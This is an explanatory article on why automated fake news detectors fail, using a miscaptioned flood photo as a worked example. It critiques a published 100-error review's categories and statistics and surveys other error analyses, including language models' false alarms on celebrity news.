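# Where automated fake news detectors fail: satire, doctored images, text-image contradictions and missing background knowledge

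## How automated detectors judge a news post

Automated fake news detection is a branch of computer science that builds programs, called detectors, to judge whether a news item is genuine. The item may be an article, a headline or a social media post, very often with a picture. A detector takes in the text, the picture or both and returns a verdict such as "real" or "fake". Researchers train detectors on datasets, which are collections of labelled posts, and then test them on other labelled posts. Outside the laboratory, detectors are mostly used to sort posts. Meta, the company that runs Facebook and Instagram, uses software to pick out posts that are likely to be misinformation and may show them lower in the feed, while independent human fact-checkers rate them, according to its page *How fact-checking works*.

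First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder*, a guide for journalists, objects to the word "fake" because much of the material is genuine content in a false context. Computer scientists have mostly kept the word, and their datasets apply it to invented stories, edited pictures, old photographs and sometimes jokes. Whether a detector can judge a given item correctly depends a good deal on its input.

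### Five kinds of detector

A text-based detector receives only words. In the standard design, described in *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and a classifier turns that list into a probability that the text is fake. Training adjusts both parts until the probabilities come close to the labels. Any pattern that separates fake from real texts in the training data can therefore raise or lower the probability. These patterns include shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label but have nothing to do with truth, such as a publisher's house style.

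An image detector does the same with pixels. It is trained on photographs and on generated or edited pictures, and it learns to detect traces such as unnatural textures or mismatched lighting. It assesses how the picture was made and does not check any accompanying claim. Fact-checkers increasingly need this kind of detection. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of the fact checks that the British organisation Full Fact published during the study period.

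A fusion model receives text and picture together, turns each into a list of numbers and combines the lists into one verdict. The argument for this approach is that when accurate text and a genuine picture are deceptive only as a pair, a program that receives just one of them cannot detect the deception. It is less clear how many posts need this treatment. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, examined 9,255 fact-checked claims and found that about 29% involved pictures, video or audio, or needed them for checking. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, cite a figure of roughly 80% for misinformation that fact-checkers have verified since 2020. The two figures come from different collections, but even the lower one is a substantial share.

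A vision-language model is a general-purpose AI model that reads text and pictures and answers questions about them. It can judge a news post without special training, given only a prompt. For example, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight such models a picture and asked whether it had been generated or edited, requesting a yes-or-no answer and a short reason. Vision-language models are also trained on data containing many facts about the world, up to a date called the knowledge cutoff.

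The fifth kind, a fact-checker that retrieves evidence, uses information from outside the post. Akhtar and colleagues divide the work into three stages: extracting a checkable claim, searching for evidence, and producing a verdict with a justification. The search can include a reverse image search, which finds web pages with the same picture or a similar one. Geng and colleagues add steps that human fact-checkers take, such as establishing a picture's original date, place and source and comparing the scene with maps and satellite images. A language model often writes the final verdict, in which case this kind differs from the prompted vision-language model in that it is connected to a search.

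### One post through a fusion model

Suppose a storm crossed a coastal town yesterday, 12 August, bringing wind but very little rain. This morning a post appears with a photograph of the high street, brown water up to the door handles of the parked cars, and the caption "Storm Ada, 12 August: our high street today". The photograph is unedited, but it shows a winter flood from six years ago. It is a miscaptioned image, which is a real photograph with a false account of what, where or when it shows. The one small clue in the picture is that the trees along the street are bare, which would be unusual in August.

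*MM-FusionNet* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fusion model in enough detail to trace how it would process the post. A language model converts the caption into a list of numbers. An image encoder trained on captioned pictures shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into a second list, which roughly summarizes its contents, here a street, water and cars. Two more learned steps bring the lists to the same length, producing *t* for the text and *v* for the picture.

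Next comes cross-modal attention, a mechanism for mixing information from one side into the other. The published formulas have a single list on each side, which leaves the attention nothing to choose between, and the step reduces to adding a transformed copy of the other list:

*t′* = *t* + *vA*, and *v′* = *v* + *tB*,

where *A* and *B* are tables of numbers that the model learned in training. A small network then computes two weights between 0 and 1, one for the text and one for the picture, and multiplies each list by its weight. On the test posts the text received 0.68 on average and the picture 0.60. The model joins the weighted lists end to end, and a last network converts the result into two probabilities, for "real" and for "fake", that add up to 1.

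Suppose a detector gives the flood post a 0.18 probability of being fake. To turn this score into a verdict, the detector uses a threshold and labels a post "fake" if its score is above that value. Choosing the more likely of the two labels is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, so the verdict here is "real".

The low score is to be expected. Neither list contains the date the photo was taken, and a more elaborate way of combining the lists would not supply it. A photo of a real flood this morning would have produced nearly the same numbers. The text and picture also match, at least in that both include a storm and a street. The bare trees conflict with the word "August", but they would affect the score only if they were still detectable after the picture was shrunk and the detector then weighed them against that word.

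### What the other four could find

The text classifier receives a short, neutral caption that names a real storm, and nothing in the wording suggests that the post is fake. Words in capital letters and talk of a cover-up might have raised the post's fake-news score, but they would also have raised the score of a truthful post written in that style.

The image detector would probably classify this image as a photograph, correctly. Yu and colleagues point out that a false claim is different from a fabricated picture, since a misdated photograph can support an untrue story even if no AI was used to make the photograph. Meta's rules for human fact-checkers, *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, make the same distinction. Edited or synthesized media is rated "Altered", while media in a false context is rated "False". A reader could mistake "this is a real photograph" for "this happened yesterday".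 *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a count across 49 fact-checking organisations in which genuine media in a false context was the most common category of visual misinformation in 2026.

A vision-language model has a better chance because it may notice that the bare trees don't fit the August date, read a poster in a shop window, or recognise the picture if many newspapers printed it six years ago. It cannot tell from its training data whether the high street flooded yesterday, because that data stops at an earlier cutoff date.

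This post may be easy for the fact-checker that retrieves evidence. A reverse image search could find the same photograph on a local newspaper's page from six years ago, which would show that the post's date is false. The method fails if the picture never appeared online before or if the search returns only new copies of the post. Sniffer, the detection system behind the chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested, combines an internal and an external check. The internal check compares the picture with the caption and might use the trees as evidence. The external check compares the claim with retrieved context, such as the old newspaper page.

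### Counting the mistakes

The fusion model classified the flood post as real although it is fake. This mistake is called a miss, or false negative. The opposite mistake, classifying a genuine post as fake, is called a false alarm, or false positive. The following invented counts show a detector's results on 1,000 posts.

| | Verdict "fake" | Verdict "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 70 caught | 30 misses | 100 |
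| Genuine posts | 45 false alarms | 855 accepted | 900 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 fake posts and 900 genuine ones. It catches 70 of the fakes, so its recall, the share of all fakes caught, is 70%. It correctly accepts 855 of the genuine posts, or 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two percentages, 82.5%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is higher at 92.5%, but it is misleading because a program that always answered "real" would score 90% without catching any fakes. That program's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

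The opposite imbalance also occurs, because professional fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 0.3% of fact-checkers' reviews concern claims that are accurate as presented. On such a sample, a program that always answers "fake" looks nearly perfect.

Studies also report precision and the F1-score. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct, which in the table is 70 out of 115, or 61%. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 65% here. Precision depends heavily on the share of fakes in the sample, even if the detector stays the same, so a figure from a dataset that is half fake does not apply to a news feed.

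Lowering the threshold makes a detector miss fewer fake posts but wrongly flag more genuine ones, and raising it does the opposite. With a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.5, the fusion model would have caught the flood post, but it would also have flagged every genuine post that scores above 0.15.

### Four types of failure

To find out why their model went wrong, He and colleagues read 100 of its mistakes and assigned each an apparent cause. Four of their categories, each covering between 10% and 35% of the mistakes, are types of failure that recur across this field. A fifth held posts that people also found hard to classify.

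- Satire and subtle wording. The text is false or misleading but reads like ordinary news. One headline from The Onion, an American satirical site, tells of a man who lowers his carbon footprint by bringing reusable bags whenever he buys petrol.
- Doctored images. Someone has edited or generated a picture so that it passes for genuine. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, First Draft reports, somebody inserted a paragraph about a threat to another school into a Miami Herald story and circulated the screenshot on Snapchat.
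- Text-image contradictions. Text and picture do not belong together, and the detector fails to register it. Jaidka and colleagues used a photograph of Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky whose false caption turned the guest into the prime minister of New Zealand.
- Missing background knowledge. The verdict depends on a fact that the post does not contain. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, give the claim that the Washington Wizards have not won a playoff series since 1979. The basketball team won one in 2017, but nothing in the wording gives that away.

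These types overlap, partly because some describe the post, such as a doctored image, while missing knowledge describes the detector. The Zelensky photograph contradicts its caption only for someone who can recognise the faces, so a reviewer could classify the mistake as a contradiction or as missing knowledge. The flood post could also be classified either way, as a contradiction because of the trees or as missing knowledge because of the date. If the poster had also painted leaves onto the branches, it would be a doctored image as well.

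Rothermel and colleagues deal with this by scoring several properties separately, each from −1 to +1: whether the media are authentic, whether the post puts them in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether the post leaves out something crucial. The flood post would score high on authenticity and low on context. Its record would still be incomplete, because the procedure stops once a post fails on context.

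People often disagree when they have to choose a single category. Borenstein and colleagues had two expert annotators sort 100 posts by how the picture misleads. The annotators chose the same broad category for 65.2% of the posts and the same subcategory for 56.8%. A second reader might also have sorted a detector's mistakes differently, which is reason enough to treat percentages for failure types with some caution.

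### Satire, and where the labels come from

Satire is a problem even before a detector runs, because someone has to decide whether it counts as fake news. A satirical story is false, but its author does not mean to deceive anyone. *Fake or Real?*, a 2020 study of Arabic satire, follows earlier work that treats satire as one of two types of fake news. *This Just In* (2017) defines real, fake and satirical news as three separate classes and collects 75 stories for each. Meta's fact-checkers also have a separate rating for satire. A detector that flags an Onion article as fake is therefore correct under one scheme and wrong under another, so the same detector can get different test results depending on the scheme.

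*r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019) presents a dataset of over a million posts from the discussion site Reddit. Satire is labelled as fake in the two-label version of the dataset and has its own class in the six-label version. Each post gets its label from the forum where it appeared, so anything users posted to the forum for The Onion counts as satire.

Borenstein and colleagues leave intent out of their categories because annotators cannot reliably judge it from content alone, even though it would be the natural way to classify a post. Some publishers exploit this difficulty. First Draft describes how, before the 2017 French election, the satirical site Le Gorafi joked that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands. Partisan Facebook pages then presented the joke as a true report, with real footage of Macron wiping his hands at a factory.

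Many label sets go back to Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher who set out seven types of misleading content in 2017 in First Draft's *Fake news. It's complicated*. She placed them on a scale that loosely measures the intent to deceive:

1. Satire or parody, which means no harm but can fool people.
2. False connection, where headline, picture or caption does not support the content, as in clickbait.
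3. Misleading content, such as a selective quotation or a massaged statistic.
4. False context, genuine content with false information about its setting.
5. Imposter content, which impersonates a genuine source, for instance by using the BBC's logo.
6. Manipulated content, such as an altered photograph.
7. Fabricated content, which is wholly false.

Wardle wrote for journalists, and satire's place on the list drew objections from the start. Dataset builders then changed the types to fit the material they had. Nakamura and colleagues adopted five of the seven because they found no Reddit forums to match the other two. Their "imposter content" consists of posts by text-generating bots, which is not what Wardle meant by the term. One of the two types they dropped is false context, which includes the flood photograph.

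## A review of 100 errors and the categories it produced

Wardle sorted posts by how they mislead, while He et al. started from posts that their detector had misjudged. In a review of less than a page, they attribute 35% of the mistakes to subtle wording and 25% to doctored pictures. How much those percentages mean depends on the detector, the test posts and some arithmetic that readers can redo from the published figures.

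### The detector and its scores

The detector is MM-FusionNet, the fusion model that classified the flood post as real. He and colleagues name two small language models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, for the text encoder but don't state which one produced the results. The image encoder is a version of CLIP.

The full model reached an F1-score of 0.938, compared with 0.917 for the text encoder alone and 0.885 for the image encoder. Joining the two lists end to end gave 0.925, attention raised that to 0.933, and the learned weights added the last 0.005. He and colleagues call this gain significant, but they never state the size of the test set. If they tested on a tenth of their data, or 8,000 posts, chance alone could move an accuracy of 0.938 by about 0.005 in either direction, which is roughly the size of the gain.

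The image encoder classified 88.5% of the posts correctly from pictures alone, which is odd because it cannot recognise a miscaptioned photograph without the caption. Perhaps most of the fakes in this dataset have visibly strange pictures. Alternatively, the encoder may have learned a shortcut. The posts came from social media platforms and news websites, and if most of the genuine ones came from news websites, a professional-looking photograph would predict the label "real" regardless of the story.

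### A dataset that nobody else can check

Anyone with the dataset, LMFND, could find out which explanation is right. It contains about 80,000 posts, each with a headline, body text and at least one picture, and about half of them are fake. He and colleagues report that annotators labelled the posts by hand. They give no download address, licence or earlier publication for LMFND, and no public copy seems to exist. Other teams do release their data. *Multimodal Fake News Detection*, for example, gives a public address for its code and its dataset, which has the similar name MFND.

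Outsiders can find flaws in a dataset when it is open. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each of many datasets. In six collections of short claims and six of longer texts, those words predicted the labels far better than they should. In one set of tweets, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician was labelled "false", so a detector trained on it could score well by reacting to politicians' names. The same test on LMFND would take an afternoon, but only He and colleagues can run it.

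MM-FusionNet's score of 0.938 on LMFND is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the dataset's posts are. *When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026) presents a fusion model with 95.1% accuracy on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, where an earlier model, DAMMFND, got 94.3%. On PHEME, a collection of Twitter posts about breaking news, DAMMFND got only 78.8%, and six other fusion models scored between 77% and 85%, according to *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026). The same model can therefore score 15 points lower on another dataset.

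### The procedure and the table

For the review, He and colleagues drew 100 misclassified posts at random from the test set, 50 false alarms and 50 misses. Judging by its precision and recall, the detector missed about 6.0% of the fakes and flagged about 6.4% of the genuine posts, so the two kinds of mistake are about equally common and the even split suits it quite well.

| Apparent reason | What He and colleagues include | Share of the 100 | 95% interval |
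|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle textual deception | Nuanced wording, imitation of news style, satire taken for fact | 35% | 26–45% |
| Convincing visual manipulation | Expertly doctored pictures, deepfakes | 25% | 18–34% |
| Misread text-image incongruity | Missed contradictions, too much weight on text or picture | 20% | 13–29% |
| Missing background knowledge | Facts about the world or about unfolding events | 10% | 6–17% |
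| Ambiguous content | Posts that people also found hard to classify | 10% | 6–17% |

The intervals in the last column follow from the sample size and are not in the original. He and colleagues do not report how many people classified the posts, how often they agreed, or how they classified a post that fits several rows, as the flood post does.

Vague definitions can greatly change how many errors are counted in a category. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) gave experts the description of an error type from a published review and asked them to find the matching errors. From the same description, the experts produced groups ranging from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. The program in that study answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but "highly nuanced language" seems no easier to define.

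All five shares are also multiples of five. Exact counts out of 100 would come out that way only about once in 600 reviews, so He and colleagues may have rounded or estimated them. Rounding would be harmless if readers knew about it, but they aren't told that a category listed at 10% could have held anything from 8 to 12 posts.

### What a sample of 100 can show

Suppose He and colleagues had drawn a different 100 mistakes from the same test set. The share of subtle wording would probably not have been exactly 35% again. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives an idea of how far it might have moved:

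*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 100, the ± term is 0.093, which gives an interval of about 26% to 44%. *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from NIST, the American standards agency, points out that this formula is unreliable for rare categories and can produce a lower limit below zero. The table therefore uses the Wilson method from the same page, which moves the upper limit for subtle wording to 45% and gives more sensible limits for the categories at 10%.

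Most readers will want to know whether subtle wording really causes more mistakes than doctored pictures do. Comparing the two intervals by eye does not settle it, because both shares come from the same 100 posts and a post that goes into one category is lost to the other. Pollsters have the same problem when they compare two candidates. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the formula for the gap between two such shares:

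(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*)

Subtle wording (35%) leads doctored pictures (25%) by 10 points, plus or minus 15. In the full set of mistakes, it could be anywhere from 25 points ahead to 5 points behind, so the order of the top two rows could be due to chance. The order of doctored pictures and misread incongruity is even less certain, with a gap of 5 points, plus or minus 13. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable, with subtle wording ahead of missing knowledge by 25 points, plus or minus 12.

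These calculations cover only sampling error. They assume that every post was sorted correctly, and given the results of Wu and colleagues, sorting mistakes may well be the larger source of error.

### Sixty explanations for fifty misses

A more serious problem is that the top two categories, as He and colleagues describe them, both explain misses, or fakes that the detector called real. One is satire mistaken for fact, and the other is expertly doctored pictures that got through. Together they account for 60 of the 100 posts, but only 50 of the 100 were misses.

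At least ten false alarms must therefore have ended up in categories that describe successful fakes. Rounding does not explain this, because even the lowest counts that round to 35 and 25 add up to 56. It is unclear what these false alarms looked like, since a genuine post with a genuine photograph contains no convincing manipulation. The reviewers may have used the picture category for any mistake that seemed to come from the picture, including real photographs that the detector treated as doctored, but the description doesn't mention such cases.

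The descriptions in the lower rows fit false alarms little better. Failing to notice a contradiction also leads a detector to miss a fake, and He and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as necessary for "detecting fake news". Only two descriptions apply equally well to missed fakes and false alarms: putting too much weight on the text or the picture, and ambiguous content.

A table of false alarms would probably have different rows, perhaps for truthful stories in a breathless style, stock photographs used as illustration, and events that are true but very unlikely. These mistakes matter to a publisher whose accurate story drops down the feed, and the review contains almost nothing about them.

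The review doesn't separate misses from false alarms within each category, so the figures for misses are also uncertain. If all 35 posts with subtle wording were misses, this category accounts for 70% of the fakes that got through. If they were split about evenly between misses and false alarms, it accounts for about 35%.

### A large share of errors can mean a low error rate

The 35% share depends on how many posts had subtle wording as well as on how often the detector got them wrong. A detector that handles a type of post well will still make many mistakes on it if the type is common enough. So even if the 35% is exactly right, it doesn't show that the detector is bad at subtle wording.

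The error rate for a type, meaning the share of posts of that type that the detector gets wrong, is

overall error rate × share of errors ÷ share of posts.

MM-FusionNet has an accuracy of 0.938, so it gets 62 of every 1,000 posts wrong, an error rate of 6.2%. About 22 of those errors would involve subtle wording. If 50 of the 1,000 posts have subtle wording, the detector fails on 43% of them, far above its overall error rate. If 300 do, it fails on about 7%, which is only slightly above the overall rate. He and colleagues did not count how many posts of each type the test set contains, so their table is consistent with both figures.

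| If the type makes up this share of all posts | Error rate for subtle wording (35% of errors) | Error rate for missing knowledge (10% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 12% |
| 10% | 22% | 6% |
| 30% | 7% | 2% |

Ranking the categories by error rate can reverse their order. If subtle wording occurs in 30% of posts and only 2% depend on outside knowledge, the error rates are 7% and 31%, so outside knowledge is by far the harder category for the detector, despite being near the bottom of the published table. Error shares show where most of the mistakes are in one collection of posts, which helps in deciding what to fix if future posts will be similar. For a different mix of posts, one needs the error rates, which require category labels on the correctly classified posts too, as in datasets that record the type of deception for every item.

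Wu and colleagues give a real example of this. Their question-answering program sometimes gave the wrong person's name when a paragraph mentioned several people, and four of the ten experts in the study independently suspected that such distractors were a weakness. The errors seemed to confirm it, since 192 of them, or 5.7% of the total, fitted the pattern. But when Wu and colleagues also counted the questions the program had answered correctly, they found that it was right 79% of the time with distractors present, compared with 68% over all questions. The experts who had believed in the weakness then dropped or revised the idea.

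### Apparent reasons and actual causes

When a detector misses a post with a doctored picture, the picture may not be the cause. A sober headline, for example, may have pushed the score towards "real". Wu and colleagues tested a similar explanation on 192 errors that seemed to be caused by a misleading name. They replaced the name in each with a meaningless symbol and ran the program again. It switched to the correct answer in 48% of the cases, which confirmed the explanation for about half of the errors. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, and in 23% it still picked the same spot in the text.

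He and colleagues could easily have done something similar. In a separate robustness test, they replaced every picture with zeros, and the F1-score fell only from 0.938 to 0.919. Repeating this on the 25 posts in the picture category would have shown how many verdicts changed without the picture. They also recorded the text and picture weights for every test post. The text weight was clearly higher in 38.5% of posts and the picture weight in 25.1%. If too much weight on either text or picture caused some of the incongruity mistakes, the weights on those 20 posts should look unusual, but He and colleagues report weights only for the whole test set.

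The phrase "convincing manipulation" describes how a picture looks to a person, which may not explain why the detector missed it. MM-FusionNet shrinks every picture before encoding it, so fine traces of editing may be lost before they reach the classifier. A clumsy forgery might then get through as easily as an expert one. If so, this category reflects a limit of the design more than the skill of the forgers, and a detector built to find traces of editing in pixels might do better on the same pictures.

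Some of the 100 errors may come from wrong labels, because a detector that correctly classifies a mislabelled post is counted as having failed. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) looked for wrong labels in datasets about whether a text agrees with its source. Language models relabelled the items, and experts then examined those where the models disagreed with the original label. This review found a considerable number of wrong labels in every dataset. In one, a statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016 had been marked as unsupported, although the source text stated it.

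Nobody outside the team can inspect the fake news labels in LMFND, but when the error rate is low, even a few wrong labels matter. Suppose that 2% of the labels in the test set are wrong and that the detector classifies nearly all of those posts correctly. Those posts would be counted as errors and would make up about 2 of the 6.2 percentage points of error, or almost a third of the posts available for review. The table has no row for wrong labels, so a reviewer who came across one would have had to invent a reason for the error or file it under ambiguous content.

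### The comparison with people

He and colleagues also compared their detector with human readers. They drew 500 posts from the test set, half of them fake, and had ten annotators classify them as real or fake from the text and pictures. At least three annotators judged each post, and a majority vote or a senior expert settled disagreements. Human accuracy was 0.945 and the detector's was 0.938, which He and colleagues describe as remarkably close.

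The reported human accuracy cannot come from the procedure the paper describes. With one final verdict for each of 500 posts, 472 correct verdicts give an accuracy of 0.944 and 473 give 0.946, but the reported figure falls between them. The human recall of 0.950 is also impossible under that procedure, since the annotators would have had to catch 237.5 of the 250 fakes. Averaging the individual judgments instead of the final verdicts could explain both numbers. In that case, the detector was compared with a typical single annotator. A majority vote usually cancels out some individual mistakes, so the panel as a whole may have outperformed the detector by more than the published figures suggest.

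The detector's own scores are possible for a sample of 500 posts, but its accuracy, precision, recall and F1-score all match those for the full test set to three decimal places. A random sample would match that closely about once in 90 draws. He and colleagues may have drawn such a sample, or they may have carried the full-test figures over into the second table.

Even at face value, the difference is 0.7 points, or three to four posts out of 500. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, so the test doesn't show whether people or the detector did better. It also doesn't show whether they failed on the same posts. If people catch most of what the detector misses, a human check of doubtful cases would be valuable even though the two scores are nearly equal. The ambiguous category suggests some overlap in their mistakes, but it covers only a tenth of those reviewed.

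The annotators could apparently recognise about 95% of the fakes just by reading the posts and looking at the pictures. Under those conditions, most people would miss a miscaptioned photograph such as the one of the flood. In the audit by Thibault and colleagues, eight experts judged claims from 29 datasets and agreed that at least half could not be validly assessed without a search for evidence. Those claims were only one or two sentences long, and longer texts were easier to assess, so the full articles in LMFND may explain part of the difference. The people who first labelled LMFND may also have worked by reading alone. The human score of 0.945 would then measure how far two groups of readers agree, and missing background knowledge would look rare among the mistakes because the labels did not depend on such knowledge.

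People do much worse on some other material. In *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025), eight master's students sorted 600 posts into five classes: real, written by people to deceive, altered in the picture, altered in the text, or altered in both. They were right 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. This figure cannot be compared directly with 0.945, because choosing among five classes is harder than choosing between two. The students' judgments of pictures are stronger evidence, since they mistook 77% of 300 generated images for real ones.

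## Other manual reviews and what makes one reliable

A hundred errors is a normal size for this kind of review. In ten published error reviews from language research, Wu and colleagues found samples of 50 to 200 mistakes, often less than 5% of all the mistakes a program had made. For *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) checked the papers from three conferences on programs that write text and found an error analysis in only 5 of the 71 that could have included one. Published reviews of fake news detectors cover anything from a single failure to every mistake in a test of 1,000 posts.

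### One failure, and tweets that fooled five models

The single failure comes from *Cross-modal Consistency Learning with Fine-grained Fusion Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023). Their fusion model, CFFN, compares each word of a post with each region of its picture, looking for agreement among closely related pairs and contradictions among loosely related ones. It caught one fake post in which the text mentioned a fish and the picture showed a fish's body with a pig's head.

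The post that CFFN missed contained the word "Together" and a picture of two people standing side by side. The model matched the word to the pair and labelled the post real. Li and colleagues explain that it lacked the outside knowledge to recognise the two people. That is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the names to the text and running the model again. They also picked the example themselves, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

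Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Multimodal Deceptive News Prediction Models*, compared mistakes across several detectors. They trained five small neural networks on tweets from 2016. One network received only the picture, one only the text, and one the text plus markers of biased or subjective language. The last two combined all three inputs in different orders. Each had to perform four tasks:

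| Task | Tweets | Best F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell clickbait, conspiracy, hoax and satire apart | 2,485 | 0.585 |
| Tell disinformation, propaganda and verified news apart | 56,691 | 0.598 |
| Separate verified news from the other two combined | 56,691 | 0.738 |
| Tell all seven classes apart | 496,929 | 0.267 |

For some tweets, the models between them predicted every possible label. The pictures in these tweets were mostly not typical of their class. A typical conspiracy tweet had a chart, for example, and a typical hoax tweet had a photographed newspaper page.

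All five models chose the same wrong label for 40% of disinformation tweets, 39% of conspiracy tweets and 37% of propaganda tweets, but for only 6% of verified news and 0.7% of satire. When five models with different inputs make the same mistake, the label may be wrong. Volkova and colleagues labelled accounts and gave each tweet its account's label, so an accurate report from a disinformation account counted as disinformation. They acknowledge this and add that human annotators tend to confuse disinformation, propaganda and conspiracy, the three classes in which the models most often made the same mistake.

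The low figure for satire may also come from the labels. If the same satirical accounts supplied tweets for both training and testing, a model could have learned to recognize their style without understanding the satire.

Volkova and colleagues report that about 31.5% of tweets fooled all five models, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for individual classes. Those figures, weighted by class size, average 14% across all seven classes and 28% across the three classes of the second task. The comparison between models is still useful, because a review of one detector, like that of He and colleagues, cannot show whether a post is hard for any detector or only for the one reviewed.

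### False alarms on celebrity news

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) examined only false alarms. Four language models classified genuine articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news, as real or fake and had to give a one-sentence reason for each answer. They received only the text, without pictures, publisher names or search results.

| Model | Gossip articles called fake (of 1,421) | Hard news articles called fake (of 379) |
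|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% (249) | 7.4% (28) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% (297) | 12.1% (46) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

For DeepSeek-V3.2 the gap is 10.1 percentage points (95% interval 6.8 to 13.4), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 has a similar gap, and the other two models have practically none. The lack of a gap doesn't make those two better detectors, because a model that labels nearly every article as real also raises few false alarms. Lai reports recall on fake articles only for DeepSeek-V3.2, at about 51%.

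The hard news in this comparison is also unusual. It includes the toxicology report on the musician Prince and new rules for the Oscars, so the gap might differ for articles about parliaments or central banks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 135 of the same gossip articles as fake. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about 52. Some genuine articles therefore seem likely to be misclassified by both models, although each also raised many false alarms that the other did not.

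Lai then tried to reduce the false alarms by changing the prompt. Reminders that celebrity news can be verified, or that the model should focus on specific claims, did not reliably help. The most successful prompt described the model as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. To test it, Lai first reran the original prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2's 249 false alarms, and the model now classified 94 of them as real, even though the settings should have made its answers repeatable. The new prompt corrected 77 of the remaining 155, or about half.

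Recall on 347 fake entertainment articles did not fall, so the prompt had not simply made the model more lenient. In a pilot test with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected only 3 of 33 false alarms and turned 7 correct verdicts into false alarms.

The one-half figure probably overstates the prompt's effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. If 94 verdicts changed with no change to the prompt, some of the other 155 would probably have changed on another rerun too. A third run of the original prompt would have shown how many.

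To look for reasons, Lai read 85 false alarms: 30 from DeepSeek-V3.2 that the new prompt had corrected, 30 that it had not, and 25 persistent ones from GPT-5.2. Lai used a keyword search to give each case a provisional category, then checked it against the article and the model's stated reason.

- In 29 cases the model treated a claim about private life, such as a romance or an illness, as impossible to verify. Entertainment reporters often confirm such stories through interviews, representatives or court filings.
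- In 21 cases it distrusted entertainment journalism as a genre.
- Six cases showed both patterns.
- The other 29 showed neither clearly.

Lai declines to estimate from this how common each reason is among all false alarms. The 85 articles were a convenience sample, one person coded them, and the categories were exploratory. The GPT-5.2 cases were also deliberately chosen for being persistent, so ordinary false alarms may have other causes. Because a third of the cases are unexplained, the two patterns are best treated as ideas to test.

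### Reviews of vision-language models

*MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the more complete reviews of mistakes by a detector that uses pictures as well as text. Its detector asks the vision-language model GPT-4o-mini whether the picture looks generated or altered, whether it matches the headline, and whether web search results support the headline. A final prompt turns the answers into a verdict. The detector made 249 mistakes in a test on 700 fake and 300 genuine posts. Shopnil and colleagues analysed all of them, which avoids the sampling error that selecting 100 would have introduced.

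Of the 249 mistakes, 103 were false alarms, and Shopnil and colleagues attribute 61.2% of these to a weak match between picture and text. Newspapers often illustrate true stories with stock photographs. One genuine article about a beached whale had a photograph of a whale that didn't confirm the location in the headline, and the detector called the article fake. It also flagged a true report of Northwestern University's victory in the Gator Bowl, an American football game, because the search found little about it. Shopnil and colleagues give no comparable breakdown of reasons for the 146 misses.

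In *WorldFact-Bench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed a program that searches the web to check pictures without captions. Each test pair has an original picture and a copy with one factual error, such as a film poster that credits an actor who was not in the film. The program checks one picture at a time and solves a pair only if it accepts the original and rejects the copy. With the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, it solved 18.5% of the pairs.

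Chen and colleagues read 200 failures, 50 from each of four kinds of check. The program has to choose a detail, read it correctly, find a source, make sure that the source concerns the same object and then compare the two. When several steps went wrong, Chen and colleagues classified the failure by the earliest mistake. 23% of the failures came from a faulty comparison, 21% from misreading the picture and 18% from a failed search. They warn that these percentages describe only the 200 failures, because the sample gives rare kinds of check the same weight as common ones.

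*WorldFact-Bench* has no captions, so it is only a partial guide to news posts. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), which analyzes the errors of models that look for misinformation in videos, is closer to them. The models often fixated on titles, brand names or slogans and built an explanation around them. When a video contained AI-generated footage, they noticed the extra material but took it for a clip from another real video. The analysis also separates the models' own failures from those of the surrounding pipeline, which is useful for any detector that depends on a search engine.

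### How to build an error taxonomy

An error taxonomy is a set of categories for a program's mistakes, with rules for using them. The steps below draw on recommendations by van Miltenburg and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, and on the strengths and omissions of the reviews above.

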